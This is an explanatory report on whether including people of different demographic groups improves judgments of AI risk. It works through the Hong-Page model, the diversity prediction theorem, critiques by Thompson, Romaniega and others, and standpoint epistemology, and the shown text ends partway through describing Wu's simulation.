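# Does including people of different demographic groups bring different ways of thinking to judgments of AI risk?

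## What is claimed about inclusion, diversity and AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will cause harm, from a biased hiring decision to a catastrophe that kills much of humanity. AI researchers, company executives and government officials make most of the judgments about it. White and Asian, English-speaking men dominate AI research, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), which cites a worry that such a community will neglect problems in India and other non-Western countries.

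Many people therefore want judgments of AI risk to include more women, more members of ethnic minorities, more working-class people, or ordinary citizens chosen by lot. They argue that this is fairer, because people who will bear a risk should have a say in it. They also argue that it improves the judgments, because a varied group notices things that a uniform group misses and so gets more answers right.

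The claim about quality has more parts than it first appears to have. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Groups with more cognitive diversity, meaning members who think in different ways, judge better.
2. Including more demographic groups raises cognitive diversity.
3. The differences in thinking that inclusion adds bear on AI risk.
4. So inclusion improves judgments of AI risk.

A large theoretical literature supports Step 1, including the Hong-Page model of 2004, in which a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. Steps 2 and 3 get much less attention, although the argument is most likely to fail there. The rest of this report is about whether those two steps hold.

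### Who makes the argument

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) come close to claiming that including people of different demographic groups would bring different ways of thinking to judgments of AI risk. They write about existential risk studies, the academic field concerned with human extinction and global catastrophe, in which AI is one of the main concerns. They cite Hong and Page for the claim that a diverse group will be more accurate than a less diverse one, even if each of its members is less accurate. They conclude that the field would better predict how humanity might die out if it invited cognitive diversity. In the next paragraph, they criticise the field for being too uniform in income, class, ideology, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality, religion and profession.

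In that passage, Cremer and Kemp go from ways of thinking to social categories without arguing that people in different categories think differently. But they also list ideology and profession, which are plausibly more closely related to how a person reasons than gender or age. Their remedy is to invite people "with different values and beliefs", which is not quite the same as inviting people from different demographic groups.

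The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put a version of the argument into official guidance. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Its central chapter, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), asks that a team diverse in "demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise, and backgrounds" inform decisions about AI risk. The chapter on the framework's readers, NIST's *Audience* (2023), gives the reason: people in diverse teams share their ideas and assumptions about a technology more openly, which brings unstated assumptions into view and helps the team spot problems, including new ones. Demographics are only one item on NIST's list, though. If a lawyer and a nurse add something to a team of programmers, the guidance comes out right even if the demographic mix added nothing. (In July 2025 the White House told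 NIST to remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, and a revision is under way.)

Others state the claim more boldly. *Let the Public Govern AI*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, says that diverse groups of users can raise insights and questions that a company's own staff would miss. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), a study of how to train AI models on people's ratings of their output, says that safety judgments "reflect specific demographic perspectives" and that inclusive methods made the models safer. It also cites Lazar and Nelson's charge that a "demographic monoculture" shapes AI safety and reduces both its legitimacy and its intellectual breadth. Someone could accept the complaint about legitimacy but doubt the one about breadth.

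### Demographic and cognitive diversity

A group is demographically diverse when its members differ in social categories such as gender, race, age, class or nationality. Much of the literature calls this identity diversity. A group is cognitively diverse when its members differ in how they represent a problem, search for answers and make predictions.

Whether one panel is "more inclusive" than another can depend on how demographic diversity is measured, even before considering how the members think. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) distinguishes three concepts of diversity. An egalitarian measure is highest when groups are evenly balanced. A representative measure is highest when the panel matches some wider population. A normic measure (from "norm") increases with distance from whichever group has long been dominant. For example, in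 a population with four ethnic groups, at 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent, one panel might draw 60, 20, 20 and 0 percent of its members from those groups, and another 0, 20, 20 and 60 percent. Both panels score the same on the egalitarian measure, because it ignores which group is which. The first panel scores higher on the representative measure, because it is closer to the population. But if the largest group has historically held power and the last group has been shut out of it, the second panel scores higher on the normic measure.

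For the cognitive kind, the standard vocabulary comes from Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan and co-author of the Hong-Page model. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, divides a person's mental tools into four types:

- A **perspective** is a way of representing a problem, and it decides which solutions look close to one another. A cook whose soup tastes bland reaches for the cumin, sees the curry powder beside it, and uses that instead. Had somebody arranged the spice rack by colour, the cook might have ended up with cinnamon.
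- A **heuristic** is a rule for looking for a better answer from where one stands, or for judging something from limited cues. "Try the jar next to this one" is a heuristic.
- An **interpretation** sorts part of the world into a category. Someone who passes a restaurant called Del Churro and files it under "Mexican restaurants" has made an interpretation.
- A **predictive model** is the rule that takes a person from what they notice to a forecast. "I like Mexican food, so I will enjoy eating there" is a predictive model, and it depends on the interpretation before it.

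People use the same tools to judge AI risk. Suppose two people hear that an AI company has promised to delay a product if it fails a safety test. One sees the company as a research institute and expects it to keep its word, while the other sees it as a firm racing its rivals and expects an excuse. They have the same facts but disagree because they categorize the company differently. Step 2 holds only if such differences go along with gender, race, age or class often enough to matter.

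Page thinks that people from different demographic groups often do bring different ways of thinking. People's perspectives and heuristics come from training, practice and life experience, and experience differs between social groups. In a later interview for Michigan Alumnus' *Office Hours*, Page goes further and says that a team without identity diversity "can be only so cognitively diverse". Yet the 2007 article also calls identity a "crude proxy" for cognitive diversity, meaning an easily observed trait that stands in for one that is hard to observe. A recent immigrant from Nairobi, a Mississippi sharecropper's grandson and the daughter of an Illinois dentist all count as African American, but the label leaves out most of what might make them think differently. The proxy can also overstate cognitive diversity. Page warns that if a company hires only Black engineers who went to Berkeley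 and attended the same summer internship, its staff will look different but may not think differently.

Standpoint theory, a philosophical account of how social position affects knowledge, holds that members of marginalised groups can come to see things about society that dominant groups overlook. But *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) stresses that belonging to such a group is not enough to gain this insight, because members also need the chance to develop it. An organisation that adds members who never had that chance may wrongly believe it has gained the insight. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that diversity of groups does not guarantee diversity of knowledge in what AI models write.

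Step 3 is about relevance, and one of Page's examples shows why it has to be a separate step. Engineers who want to improve a car's fuel efficiency will probably get good ideas from somebody who thinks about the weight of the parts, but none from somebody who thinks about their colour. Both perspectives are new, but only the first contains information about the problem.

Steps 2 and 3 do sometimes both hold. *Collective virtue epistemology and the value of identity diversity*, by Kim, retells Page's story about how 10 percent of videos uploaded to YouTube were arriving upside down. A left-handed person who heard of the problem pointed out that left-handed people tend to turn their phones the opposite way from right-handed people. A physical trait had given this person the knowledge needed to solve the problem. Left-handedness is hardly a social identity, as Kim admits, and nobody could have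 planned for it to matter, but this is the kind of case that believers in steps 2 and 3 have in mind.

Kim also argues that a demographic mix can help without relying on step 2. People who expect disagreement from someone unlike them may prepare more carefully and discuss for longer, whether or not that person thinks differently. Inclusion would then improve judgment, but in a different way from the one described in the four-step argument.

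### Four kinds of question about AI risk

"Judging AI risk" covers several tasks, and there is no reason to expect inclusion to help equally with all of them.

| Kind of question | Example | What would make one answer better than another |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | Will this safeguard hold? | Whether attackers get past it |
| Predictive | How likely is a catastrophe? | Whether events happen about as often as the forecaster said they would |
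| Institutional | Will this company keep its safety promises? | Whether the company keeps them |
| Evaluative | What risk is acceptable, and for whom? | Disputed |

On technical, predictive and institutional questions, "judging better" clearly means coming closer to how things are or will turn out. People agree on what accuracy would be, but they may lack the evidence to check it. Cremer and Kemp discuss the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe, and say it is unclear how anyone would evaluate its accuracy. A catastrophe happens once or not at all, so a single estimate of its probability has no track record. One can at least test the people who make such estimates on smaller forecasts that resolve sooner, and hope that their skill carries over.

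There is no agreed standard for a good answer to an evaluative question. Suppose everyone accepts that a new AI model carries a one in ten thousand chance of helping somebody carry out a mass killing. They can still disagree about whether to release it, and nothing that happens afterwards will prove either side right. Some philosophers think there are moral truths that a group can get closer to or further from. Others think a good answer is one that the affected people would accept after an informed discussion. On that second view, including those people is part of what makes the answer good, so inclusion improves the judgment by definition, even if everyone thinks alike, and steps 2 and 3 are unnecessary.

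The evaluative questions are easy to overlook because they tend to be framed in technical terms. AI developers mostly express the risk they will accept as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that these thresholds stand in for the likelihood and severity of harm without stating either. Whoever sets a threshold is still deciding how much risk other people will live with. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer zero for how it set its risk tolerance, partly because there was no evidence that it had asked the public what levels of risk they found acceptable. The complaint predates the current AI industry. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which concerns physics experiments, objected to letting whichever scientists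 a laboratory chose to consult decide the acceptable level of catastrophe risk by their personal criteria.

Evaluative questions depend partly on facts, and a varied group might know more of those facts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that infrastructure damage a rich country could withstand may be catastrophic in a poorer one. A person from the poorer country may know this when others in the group do not.

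Sorting the questions also shows where step 2 is most likely to hold. Page expects identity to lead to different perspectives most directly on public policy, because life experience frames how people see social issues, and less directly on scientific and technical problems. If that is right, demographic inclusion should help more with evaluative and perhaps institutional questions than with whether a safeguard works. A forum post, *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, proposes a similar division for different reasons. Citizens' assemblies would state what society values and how much risk it will bear, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because they have the knowledge and can work fast.

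### Fairness as a separate reason

Epistemic reasons for inclusion appeal to better judgment. Reasons of fairness and legitimacy are independent of them. A person whose life an AI system could ruin has a claim to be heard even if they think exactly as the experts do, so inclusion can be justified even if step 2 is false. Cremer and Kemp offer two further arguments that do not depend on step 2. The first is that the future of humanity is a shared project, so anyone who leaves some people's views out of it owes a compelling reason. The second is that democratic control works as a fail-safe, since ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to approve sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a utopia in space.

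Advocates often mix the two kinds of reason. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) praise random selection for its "unique array of voices and lived experiences", which sounds like a point about thinking. The benefits they then name are recommendations that follow the population's preferences more closely and that people are more likely to accept. These benefits make a policy better, but they don't make a forecast more accurate.

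Fazelpour and De-Arteaga see a danger in valuing diversity only for its effect on performance. They argue that an employer who does this treats a uniform group as the normal case, and expects people from marginalised groups, but not existing members, to justify their presence by showing that they improve the output.

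## What kind of difference do the diversity theorems require?

Step 1, the claim that cognitively diverse groups judge better, rests largely on two mathematical results. The Hong-Page model is about groups that search for a good solution to a problem, and the diversity prediction theorem is about groups that average their estimates of a number. Advocates of demographic inclusion cite such results, but neither has a variable for gender, race, age or class. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, Hong and Page (2004) write that their paper is only about "functional diversity", their term for cognitive diversity. They find it plausible that race, gender and age influence how people think, but they don't try to show it, and the mathematics doesn't depend on it.

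### The Hong-Page model

In the model, the possible solutions to a problem sit on a ring of numbered positions. Each position has a value that measures how good that solution is. For example, the positions might be designs for a petrol engine, and the values their efficiency.

A problem solver, or agent, starts somewhere on the ring and looks for a higher value. It can't see the whole ring, so it searches using its heuristic, a short ordered list of step sizes. An agent with steps (1, 4, 11) first looks one place to the right and moves there if the value is higher. Then it looks four places to the right of its current position, then eleven, then one again, and so on. When none of its steps leads to a higher value, it stops, and the next agent starts from that position. The agents keep taking turns until none of them can find a higher value.

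A ring with eight positions is enough to see how this works.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

Agent A has steps (1, 2) and starts at position 1, which has value 3. The value one place to the right is 1, so A stays put. The value two places to the right is 5, so A moves to position 3. From there A can reach only the values 2 and 4, so it stops at position 3, with value 5.

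Agent B has steps (3, 1). From position 1, which has value 3, B can reach only the values 2 and 1, so it stays there. But if A first gets stuck at position 3 and B takes over, B steps three places to position 6, which has the highest value on the ring, 9.

B did badly alone because of where it started. Averaged over all eight starting points, A and B each reach 6.75 on their own, so they have the same ability. Together, with A going first, they reach 8.25.

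If we replace B with a second agent that has A's steps, (1, 2), the pair stops at 5, because the second agent gets stuck where the first did. That holds even if the first is a 60-year-old woman from Lagos and the second is a 25-year-old man from Oslo. Twin sisters with steps (1, 2) and (3, 1) would reach 9. Demographic labels matter in this model only if they correlate with step sizes, and finding out whether they do requires evidence about people from outside the model.

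Some differences in step sizes don't help either. Suppose agent C has steps (2, 1), which are A's steps in the opposite order. C also goes from position 1 to position 3 and gets stuck there, so A and C together reach only 5. Hong and Page measure the diversity of two agents as the share of places where their lists of steps differ. By that measure, B and C are both as different from A as an agent can be, but only B helps, because it can move from the position where A gets stuck.

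These agents share a perspective because they all see the solutions in the same order around the ring. An agent with another perspective would arrange the solutions differently, so "one place to the right" would lead to a different solution. Hong and Page report similar results from experiments in which the agents shared a heuristic but had different perspectives.

### The original simulation

In their main experiment, Hong and Page used a ring of 2,000 positions with random values between 0 and 100. Each agent had three different steps between 1 and 12, which allows 1,320 possible agents. They scored every agent by the average value it reached alone from all starting points, then compared a group of the ten highest scorers with ten agents drawn at random. They also tried larger groups and longer steps, and averaged each comparison over 50 trials.

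| Set-up | Best agents | Random agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 agents, steps up to 12 | 92.56 | 94.53 |
| 20 agents, steps up to 12 | 93.78 | 94.72 |
| 10 agents, steps up to 20 | 93.52 | 96.08 |

The random groups did better in all three set-ups, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. This result is robust within this kind of experiment. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment on 1,000 random rings with groups of nine, and the random group did better on 97.6 percent of them.

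The group of best agents does worse than the random group because its members resemble each other. On one of the rings that Grim and colleagues describe, all nine top agents had both 4 and 12 among their three steps. After the first member of such a group has tried its steps, the others have few new ones to try. The random agents are individually a little worse, but they get stuck in different places.

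The randomly chosen agents are only a little worse individually than the best ones. In one run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3, so the random group gained variety while losing very little ability. A panel that replaced AI engineers with people who had never written a program would lose much more ability on a technical question.

### The theorem's conditions

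Hong and Page also proved a theorem to explain the simulation. Page puts its conditions in plain words:

1. **The problem is hard.** No single person always finds the best solution.
2. **Everyone is competent.** Each person has some tools that suit the problem and gets stuck in only a limited number of places.
3. **The people are diverse.** For any solution short of the best one, somebody in the pool can improve on it.
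4. **The pool is large, and the group is more than a handful.** If only fifteen people are available, the best ten will be varied anyway.

If all four hold, a randomly chosen group will almost always do better than a group of the best individuals.

The third condition requires that for every dead end, somebody knows a way out, so it isn't enough for people to differ. Agents A and B don't meet it on the eight-position ring, even though they do well together. Both get stuck at position 8, which has value 6, and only an agent with a step of 6 could get from there to the position with value 9. Adding agents who differ from A and B in other ways won't help.

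The second condition limits who can usefully join. Page imagines a firm deciding whether to hire a skateboarder with tattoos and piercings. If the firm designs tennis shoes, he may be a good hire. If it trades financial derivatives and he gave up maths in fifth grade, it should look elsewhere. Competence also depends on the problem in AI risk. A nurse may know better than any engineer whether ward staff would notice a chatbot's mistake, but have no way to tell whether a safeguard against hackers will work.

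Page's list leaves out another condition. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that everyone in the model must rank the solutions in the same way, though they can differ in how they search. Suppose B thinks the solution at position 6 is worse than the one at position 3. Then B won't move to position 6, and the group stays where A left it. A and B would disagree about whether the group had missed the best solution.

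This matters for the evaluative questions about AI risk, on which people disagree partly because they want different things. Cremer and Kemp want existential risk studies to include people with different values and beliefs, but the theorem can't support including people for their different values. The policy questions on which Page expects identity to matter most are also the ones on which people are least likely to rank the outcomes alike.

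The theorem also assumes that nobody ever makes a solution worse. Romaniega shows how much depends on this by proving a theorem with the opposite result. In this version, one agent can undo another's move, and the group then stops in disagreement. A group with little variety whose members never make a solution worse always finds the best solution, while a group with plenty of variety in which one member makes one particular solution worse sometimes fails to. Romaniega uses this to show that either result can be reached by choosing the assumptions, and doesn't claim that it tells us anything about real groups.

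Hong and Page warn that, in practice, demographically diverse groups often have more conflict, more trouble communicating and less trust, and they say their model leaves communication out.

### Is the theorem trivial?

The best-known attack on the theorem is *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* by Abigail Thompson, a mathematician at the University of California, Davis. She argues that the theorem was false as first stated and is trivial once corrected.

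It was false because the formal version of the third condition requires only that, for any solution short of the best, somebody can move to a different one, which need not be better. If two solutions are equally good, one agent can move the group from the first to the second and another can move it back, without getting any closer to the best one. Assuming that no two solutions are equally good is enough to fix this. Grim and colleagues note that by 2007 Page had already added an assumption that deals with the problem.

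The charge of triviality is more serious. Thompson explains it with a die. Suppose each face stands for a different agent, and you can make as many copies of each agent as you like. If you choose a random group by rolling the die fifty times, it will almost certainly contain all six agents. If you instead roll it 10,000 times and keep the fifty best agents, you will almost certainly have fifty copies of the single best one. In the model, fifty copies of an agent do no better than one, because they all get stuck in the same places. So the theorem compares all the agents, including the best one, with the best one alone, and it is no surprise that the full group does better.

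Ten copies of a house-painting algorithm will paint the same wall ten times, as Thompson says, but ten people won't. Nobody choosing a panel on AI risk has to choose between fifty copies of one type of expert and a group containing every type of thinker.

Hong and Page partly anticipated this. They say the identical agents are an artefact of the simple version of their theorem, which has a finite number of solutions, and that in a more general version the best agents become similar but need not be identical. But we still don't know how similar the best people in a real field are. If they trained in different disciplines and get stuck on different things, a group of the best already has the kind of diversity that matters for the theorem.

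Thompson's other main objection is to the simulation. If diversity explains why the random groups win, groups chosen to be as diverse as possible should do even better. Thompson tested this with Hong and Page's own measure of diversity, and the maximally diverse groups all did worse than the median random group. On this view, the simulation illustrates that random procedures often beat deterministic ones, which computer scientists have long known.

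The reply to this objection is convincing. Grim and colleagues built groups whose members had as many different step sizes as possible between them, and these groups did significantly better than random ones. So variety explains the result, but Hong and Page measured the wrong kind. Their measure gives a high score to a pair like A and C, who have the same steps in a different order. Groups benefit instead from *coverage*, meaning how many of the available heuristics their members have between them.

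Thompson also points out that the same number could be called "hostility", since it counts how often two lists differ. The simulation would then seem to show that groups of people who hate each other solve problems best. Grim and colleagues answer that the same objection applies to almost any computer model in the social sciences. That is fair, but it means someone has to show separately that a given difference between people works like a difference in step sizes.

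Daniel Kuehn, in a 2017 reply to Thompson, defended the way political theorists use the theorem. According to Grim and colleagues, he showed that most of Thompson's objections do little to weaken it. Hélène Landemore, the theorist who relies on it most, argues that democracy makes better decisions than rule by a few because including everybody maximises cognitive diversity. She has said that a random group of people who think differently is better than a bunch of Einsteins. Romaniega objects that this confuses an assumption with a conclusion. The theorem *assumes* that a group of Einsteins is no better than one Einstein, and the random group that outperforms him probably includes him.

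Even if Kuehn is right and Romaniega is wrong, Landemore's argument has another gap. Landemore writes, in a passage Romaniega quotes, that inclusive decision-making "can be expected to be correlated with greater cognitive diversity". This is step 2, and no version of the theorem proves it. The assumption is safe when everybody takes part, because the group then has every heuristic that anybody has. But a panel of fifty leaves almost everybody out, so it matters whether choosing people by gender or age brings in more of the missing heuristics than choosing them by lot or by profession.

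### What happens when the experts are really experts

The "best" agents in the original simulation aren't experts in any ordinary sense. The values on the ring are random, so how well a heuristic works on one ring doesn't predict how well it will work on the next. Grim and colleagues say these agents might be better described as the luckiest. By contrast, an expert on fuel efficiency should be able to judge next year's cars as well as this year's.

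To allow for this kind of expertise, they made the ring smoother. They gave random values only to some positions, spaced a certain average distance apart, and filled the gaps with straight lines, so that the ring had slopes and valleys. On these rings, some heuristics are good in general. Nearly all the best agents have a step of 1, which helps them climb slopes, and as the rings get smoother, nearly all of them also have a step of 12, which helps them jump across valleys.

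Once the average distance between the random values went above 4, the groups of the best agents beat the random groups by a small but consistent margin. So in this version, diversity lost its advantage at roughly the point where differences in ability became meaningful.

Other changes restored the random groups' advantage. When agents could take steps of up to 24 places, random groups won again on rings where they had been losing. They also did better when groups were larger, and when all the agents searched at once from the same point and the group moved to the best position any of them found. Groups that mixed top performers with random agents often beat both groups of only top performers and groups of only random agents.

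How this applies to AI risk depends on whether skill carries over from one question to the next. Someone who has broken through the safeguards of twenty AI models will probably be good at breaking through those of the twenty-first, so a panel judging whether a safeguard will hold should include such people. It is much less clear that anybody has a similar skill at forecasting a catastrophe that has never happened.

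Grim and colleagues also warn against drawing policies directly from the model. They discuss a paper that expresses the hope that more gender diversity would lead to more discoveries in science and engineering. They reply that Hong and Page's result supports this no more than their own results on smooth rings support the opposite.

### A replication that doubts the models altogether

Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) also reran the simulation in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and found a simpler reason why the random groups win. There are only twelve possible steps, and ten agents with three steps each have thirty between them, counting repeats. In nearly half of the runs, the random group had all twelve, so it could try every possible step. A group that can do this will beat a group with only some of the steps, however well chosen they are.

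For most real problems, nobody could list all the possible approaches, let alone find ten people who together have all of them. So a demographically mixed panel might well add some new heuristics and still cover a far smaller share of the possible approaches than the random groups did in the simulation.

Reijula and Kuorikoski then built a version with a pattern that able agents can exploit. They added to the random ring a "stairway" of rising values, which agents can climb if they have the right steps. The best agents clearly outperformed the random ones when the group was small and the stairway needed only a few different steps, but the random agents had a slight advantage when the group was large and the stairway needed many.

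They also tested an older model of Hong and Page's, in which a solution is a string of yes-or-no decisions and a heuristic flips some of them. When the starting point and the order of the heuristics varied at random, they found no systematic difference between the best groups and the random ones. They conclude that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence about whether or when it does. They still think cognitive diversity probably helps groups in various ways.

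They remark that seeking diversity for its own sake makes sense when you don't know which heuristics a group is missing, but that when you do know, it makes more sense to look for people who have them. A committee that doesn't know how hospitals use AI would do better to invite someone who works in one than to invite people at random.

### The diversity prediction theorem

Many judgments of AI risk are estimates, such as the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by some date. People each give a number, and somebody may take the average, but they don't take turns improving a shared solution. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, a simulation study, reports that earlier research found diversity to matter more than ability for estimates of this kind, but less for difficult technical problems.

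The theorem about estimates is an equation:

**squared error of the average = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates**

The variance is the average squared distance between the individual estimates and their own average. Suppose the true number is 30 and three people guess 20, 40 and 60. Their average is 40, which is off by 10, so its squared error is 100. The individual guesses are off by 10, 10 and 30, so their average squared error is (100 + 100 + 900) / 3 = 366.7. They are 20, 0 and 20 away from their own average, so the variance is (400 + 0 + 400) / 3 = 266.7. The equation holds, since 366.7 − 266.7 = 100.

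The equation holds for any numbers. Each person's error is the difference between their guess and the average guess, plus the difference between the average guess and the truth. When you square these errors and take the mean, the cross terms cancel because the differences from the average guess add up to zero. The mean squared error therefore equals the variance of the guesses plus the squared error of the average guess.

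Page applies the diversity prediction theorem to seven experts who predicted the order in which teams would pick players in the 2005 NFL draft. Their average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the squared error of their averaged prediction was 34.4. The best single expert's error was 75. Page concludes that diversity matters as much as individual ability, and calls this a mathematical fact.

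It is true that both terms have the same weight in the equation. But you usually can't change one and leave the other alone, because both depend on the same guesses. Here are four groups trying to guess a number whose true value is 30:

| Guesses | Average squared individual error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40, 40, 60 | 366.7 | 88.9 | 277.8 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 366.7 | 266.7 | 100 |
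| 10, 40, 70 | 700 | 600 | 100 |
| 20, 40, 90 | 1,266.7 | 866.7 | 400 |

The second group differs from the first in one person, who guesses 10 too low instead of 10 too high. Individual error stays the same, the variance goes up, and the average gets much better. This is the case that advocates of diversity have in mind. In the third group the variance more than doubles again, but individual error rises by the same amount and the average is no better. In the fourth group the variance is higher still, and the average is off by 20, compared with 10 for the second group. So more variance improves the average only for a given level of individual error.

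Page has sometimes overlooked this. In a lecture that Romaniega quotes, Page explains the madness of crowds by saying that a large collective error requires people to be both wrong on average and alike. The fourth group is a counterexample, since its guesses vary widely and their average is still badly wrong. Romaniega adds that Page gets the point right elsewhere.

"Diversity" also has a different meaning in this theorem than in the Hong-Page model. Here it means only that people's answers differ. Two people who both say 40 add no variance, however differently they reason, while two who reason identically from different news reports may add a lot, as may somebody who picks a number at random. A newcomer improves the average only if their error offsets the errors of the people already there without being too large itself. Whether adding another demographic group improves the average depends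 on which way each group tends to be wrong.

When estimates vary more, their average can be less accurate. Nash (2014), in *The Curious Anomaly of Skewed Judgment Distributions and Systematic Error*, models how people estimate things from cues, such as judging an ox's weight from its height and how far its ribs show. In the model, people misread some of the cues, which scatters their estimates and also pulls the average towards what is typical. The model therefore predicts that more variance will go with more collective error. Nash tested it on 3,053 surveys of economists' estimates for the US economy and found strong support for it.

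Nash could check the economists' estimates because the true figures came out later. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so nobody can calculate either of the error terms in the equation, only the variance. If a panel adds members from new demographic groups and its estimates become more spread out, it can't tell from the spread alone whether the average has moved closer to the truth or further away.

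## Why would social identity affect how a person reasons?

For step 2 to hold, something has to make people from different demographic groups think differently. Experience is the most obvious candidate. In the Michigan Alumnus interview, Page says that identity drives people's interests and goals, and affects how they see the world and how others treat them. If colleagues treat a woman and a man at the same firm differently, the two will learn different things about how the firm works.

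Page imagines an analyst at the US National Security Agency with top grades from an elite university. The analyst might expect someone similar to make a better colleague than a Turkish immigrant who struggled at a mid-tier college. Page thinks this ignores the immigrant's deep knowledge of Turkish culture, command of the language and experience as an outsider.

Most of what the immigrant brings is knowledge. Page counts differences in what people know as cognitive diversity, so by that definition the example supports step 2. But the Hong-Page model depends on people searching differently, and it is harder to show that experience changes how someone reasons from facts everyone already has. Knowledge is also easier to pass on, because once the immigrant has explained a Turkish idiom, every analyst can understand it.

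Experience of a religion may change more than what a person knows. In *Positionality and Homogeneity in Social Research*, the sociologist Musa al-Gharbi compares an atheist scholar who can recite a faith's history and doctrines with a believer who has had religious experiences and belongs to a religious community. The two may know the same facts, but they will tend to differ on what religion means and how doctrine relates to practice. This is close to what Page calls a difference in perspective.

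Even if experience works this way, Page's claim is that there is a limit to how cognitively diverse a team without identity diversity can be. We can't infer from it how close a given team is to that limit. A physicist, a union organiser and a priest who are all white men may think less alike than three economists from different demographic groups.

### Standpoint epistemology

Standpoint theory, also called standpoint epistemology, is more specific about which experiences matter. It began with the Marxist idea that workers can understand capitalism in a way that owners don't. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding, Dorothy Smith, Patricia Hill Collins and others extended this idea to women and other groups without social and economic privilege.

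In *Why Standpoint Matters*, Wylie (2003) separates two claims. The milder one is that people's social location, meaning their place in a system of power, shapes and limits what they know. The more controversial one, called the inversion thesis, is that people with less power may know some things better than people with more.

Wylie illustrates the inversion thesis with Blanche, the heroine of Barbara Neely's detective novel *Blanche on the Lam*, a Black domestic worker who uncovers the murderous secrets of a rich white family in North Carolina. The family talks in front of her as if she weren't there, so she hears what outsiders don't. She checks what she hears with a network of people in similar positions. Because her living depends on reading her employers' characters, she has also developed what Wylie calls "inferential heuristics" for working out their motives. These are heuristics in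 Page's sense, so the example involves a way of thinking as well as knowledge of facts.

Blanche is fictional, so the example shows how such an advantage could arise but not how often it does. Each part of the example is at least plausible on its own. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* (2024) lists three reasons why oppressed people might understand oppression better than others: they have more informative experiences of it, more incentive to learn about it, and contact with people who know about it.

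The advantage has limits. Wylie cites the philosopher Uma Narayan's point that oppression often includes being shut out of education. Workers in a Mexican border factory will know in detail how managers get the most out of them, but may not know why international capital moved the factory there from West Virginia. Someone refused benefits by an automated system may know how the appeals office treats people but nothing about how the system was built. Wylie writes in *Feminist philosophy of science* that social position makes a "contingent, problem or domain-specific difference" to what people know.

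### Available but not automatic

In *That's Above My Paygrade*, Tilton (2024) argues that belonging to a marginalised group isn't enough for this kind of insight, partly because some marginalised people sincerely accept the ideologies that oppress them. On the usual account, everybody has a social location, but people achieve a standpoint only by thinking critically about that location, often through political work with others who share it.

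The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright objects to the achievement requirement because it lets educated people decide in advance which views count. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, quotes his complaint that achieving a standpoint seems to mean coming "to agree with what people with humanities Ph.Ds already think". Bright would instead define a marginalised group's standpoint as the view that a majority of its affected members would vote for. Milanovich replies that this gives up standpoint theory's critical purpose, since unjust social structures may have shaped what the majority believes.

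Neither view supports adding one member of each group to a panel. If Bright is right, a group's standpoint is a majority opinion, and you need a survey to find it. If Milanovich is right, you need to know who has done the critical thinking, which a demographic form doesn't record.

But step 2 doesn't need the strong version of the inversion thesis. *Epistemic Diversity and Epistemic Advantage* (Jeong, 2024) distinguishes it from a weak version. The strong version is that marginalisation makes people better at inquiry across a whole field, with money, training and other resources held fixed. The weak version is only that it lets them see or do some things that others can't. For example, a low-caste woman in India may be especially well placed to find out why low-caste women struggle to get relief after a disaster. Jeong compares this to having a statistics degree, which equips you for certain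 jobs in development studies but doesn't make you better at development studies in general.

Jeong considers the weak version trivial as a separate theory of why science needs marginalised people. But it is enough for step 2, because a varied group gains from members who notice different things, regardless of who is the better inquirer. If marginalised people were better judges across the board, as the strong version claims, the best panel would consist entirely of marginalised people rather than a mix.

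The alternative Jeong describes comes from feminist empiricists such as Helen Longino, who argue that people in a field don't notice an assumption they all share. Somebody who doesn't share it can reveal it by explaining the same facts without it. Outsiders may also collect evidence that insiders don't look for. One example given is the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch, who explained things that European and American economics had not, partly because he could and did collect data on Argentina. The two schools now agree on a lot, but *25 Years of Feminist Empiricism and Standpoint Theory* (Intemann, 2010) finds that they still disagree about which kind of diversity benefits science.

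### Wu's model of marginal knowledge

Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, used a computer simulation to show one way a marginalised group could come to know more than a dominant one. The simulated agents have to find out which of two options is better, like doctors comparing two drugs. They all know that drug A works half the time. Drug B works slightly more often, but the agents know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A.

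Each agent starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better. In every round, agents who are more than 50 percent confident try B, and the rest use A. They then share their results and update their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They learn nothing from using A, because they already know how often it works.

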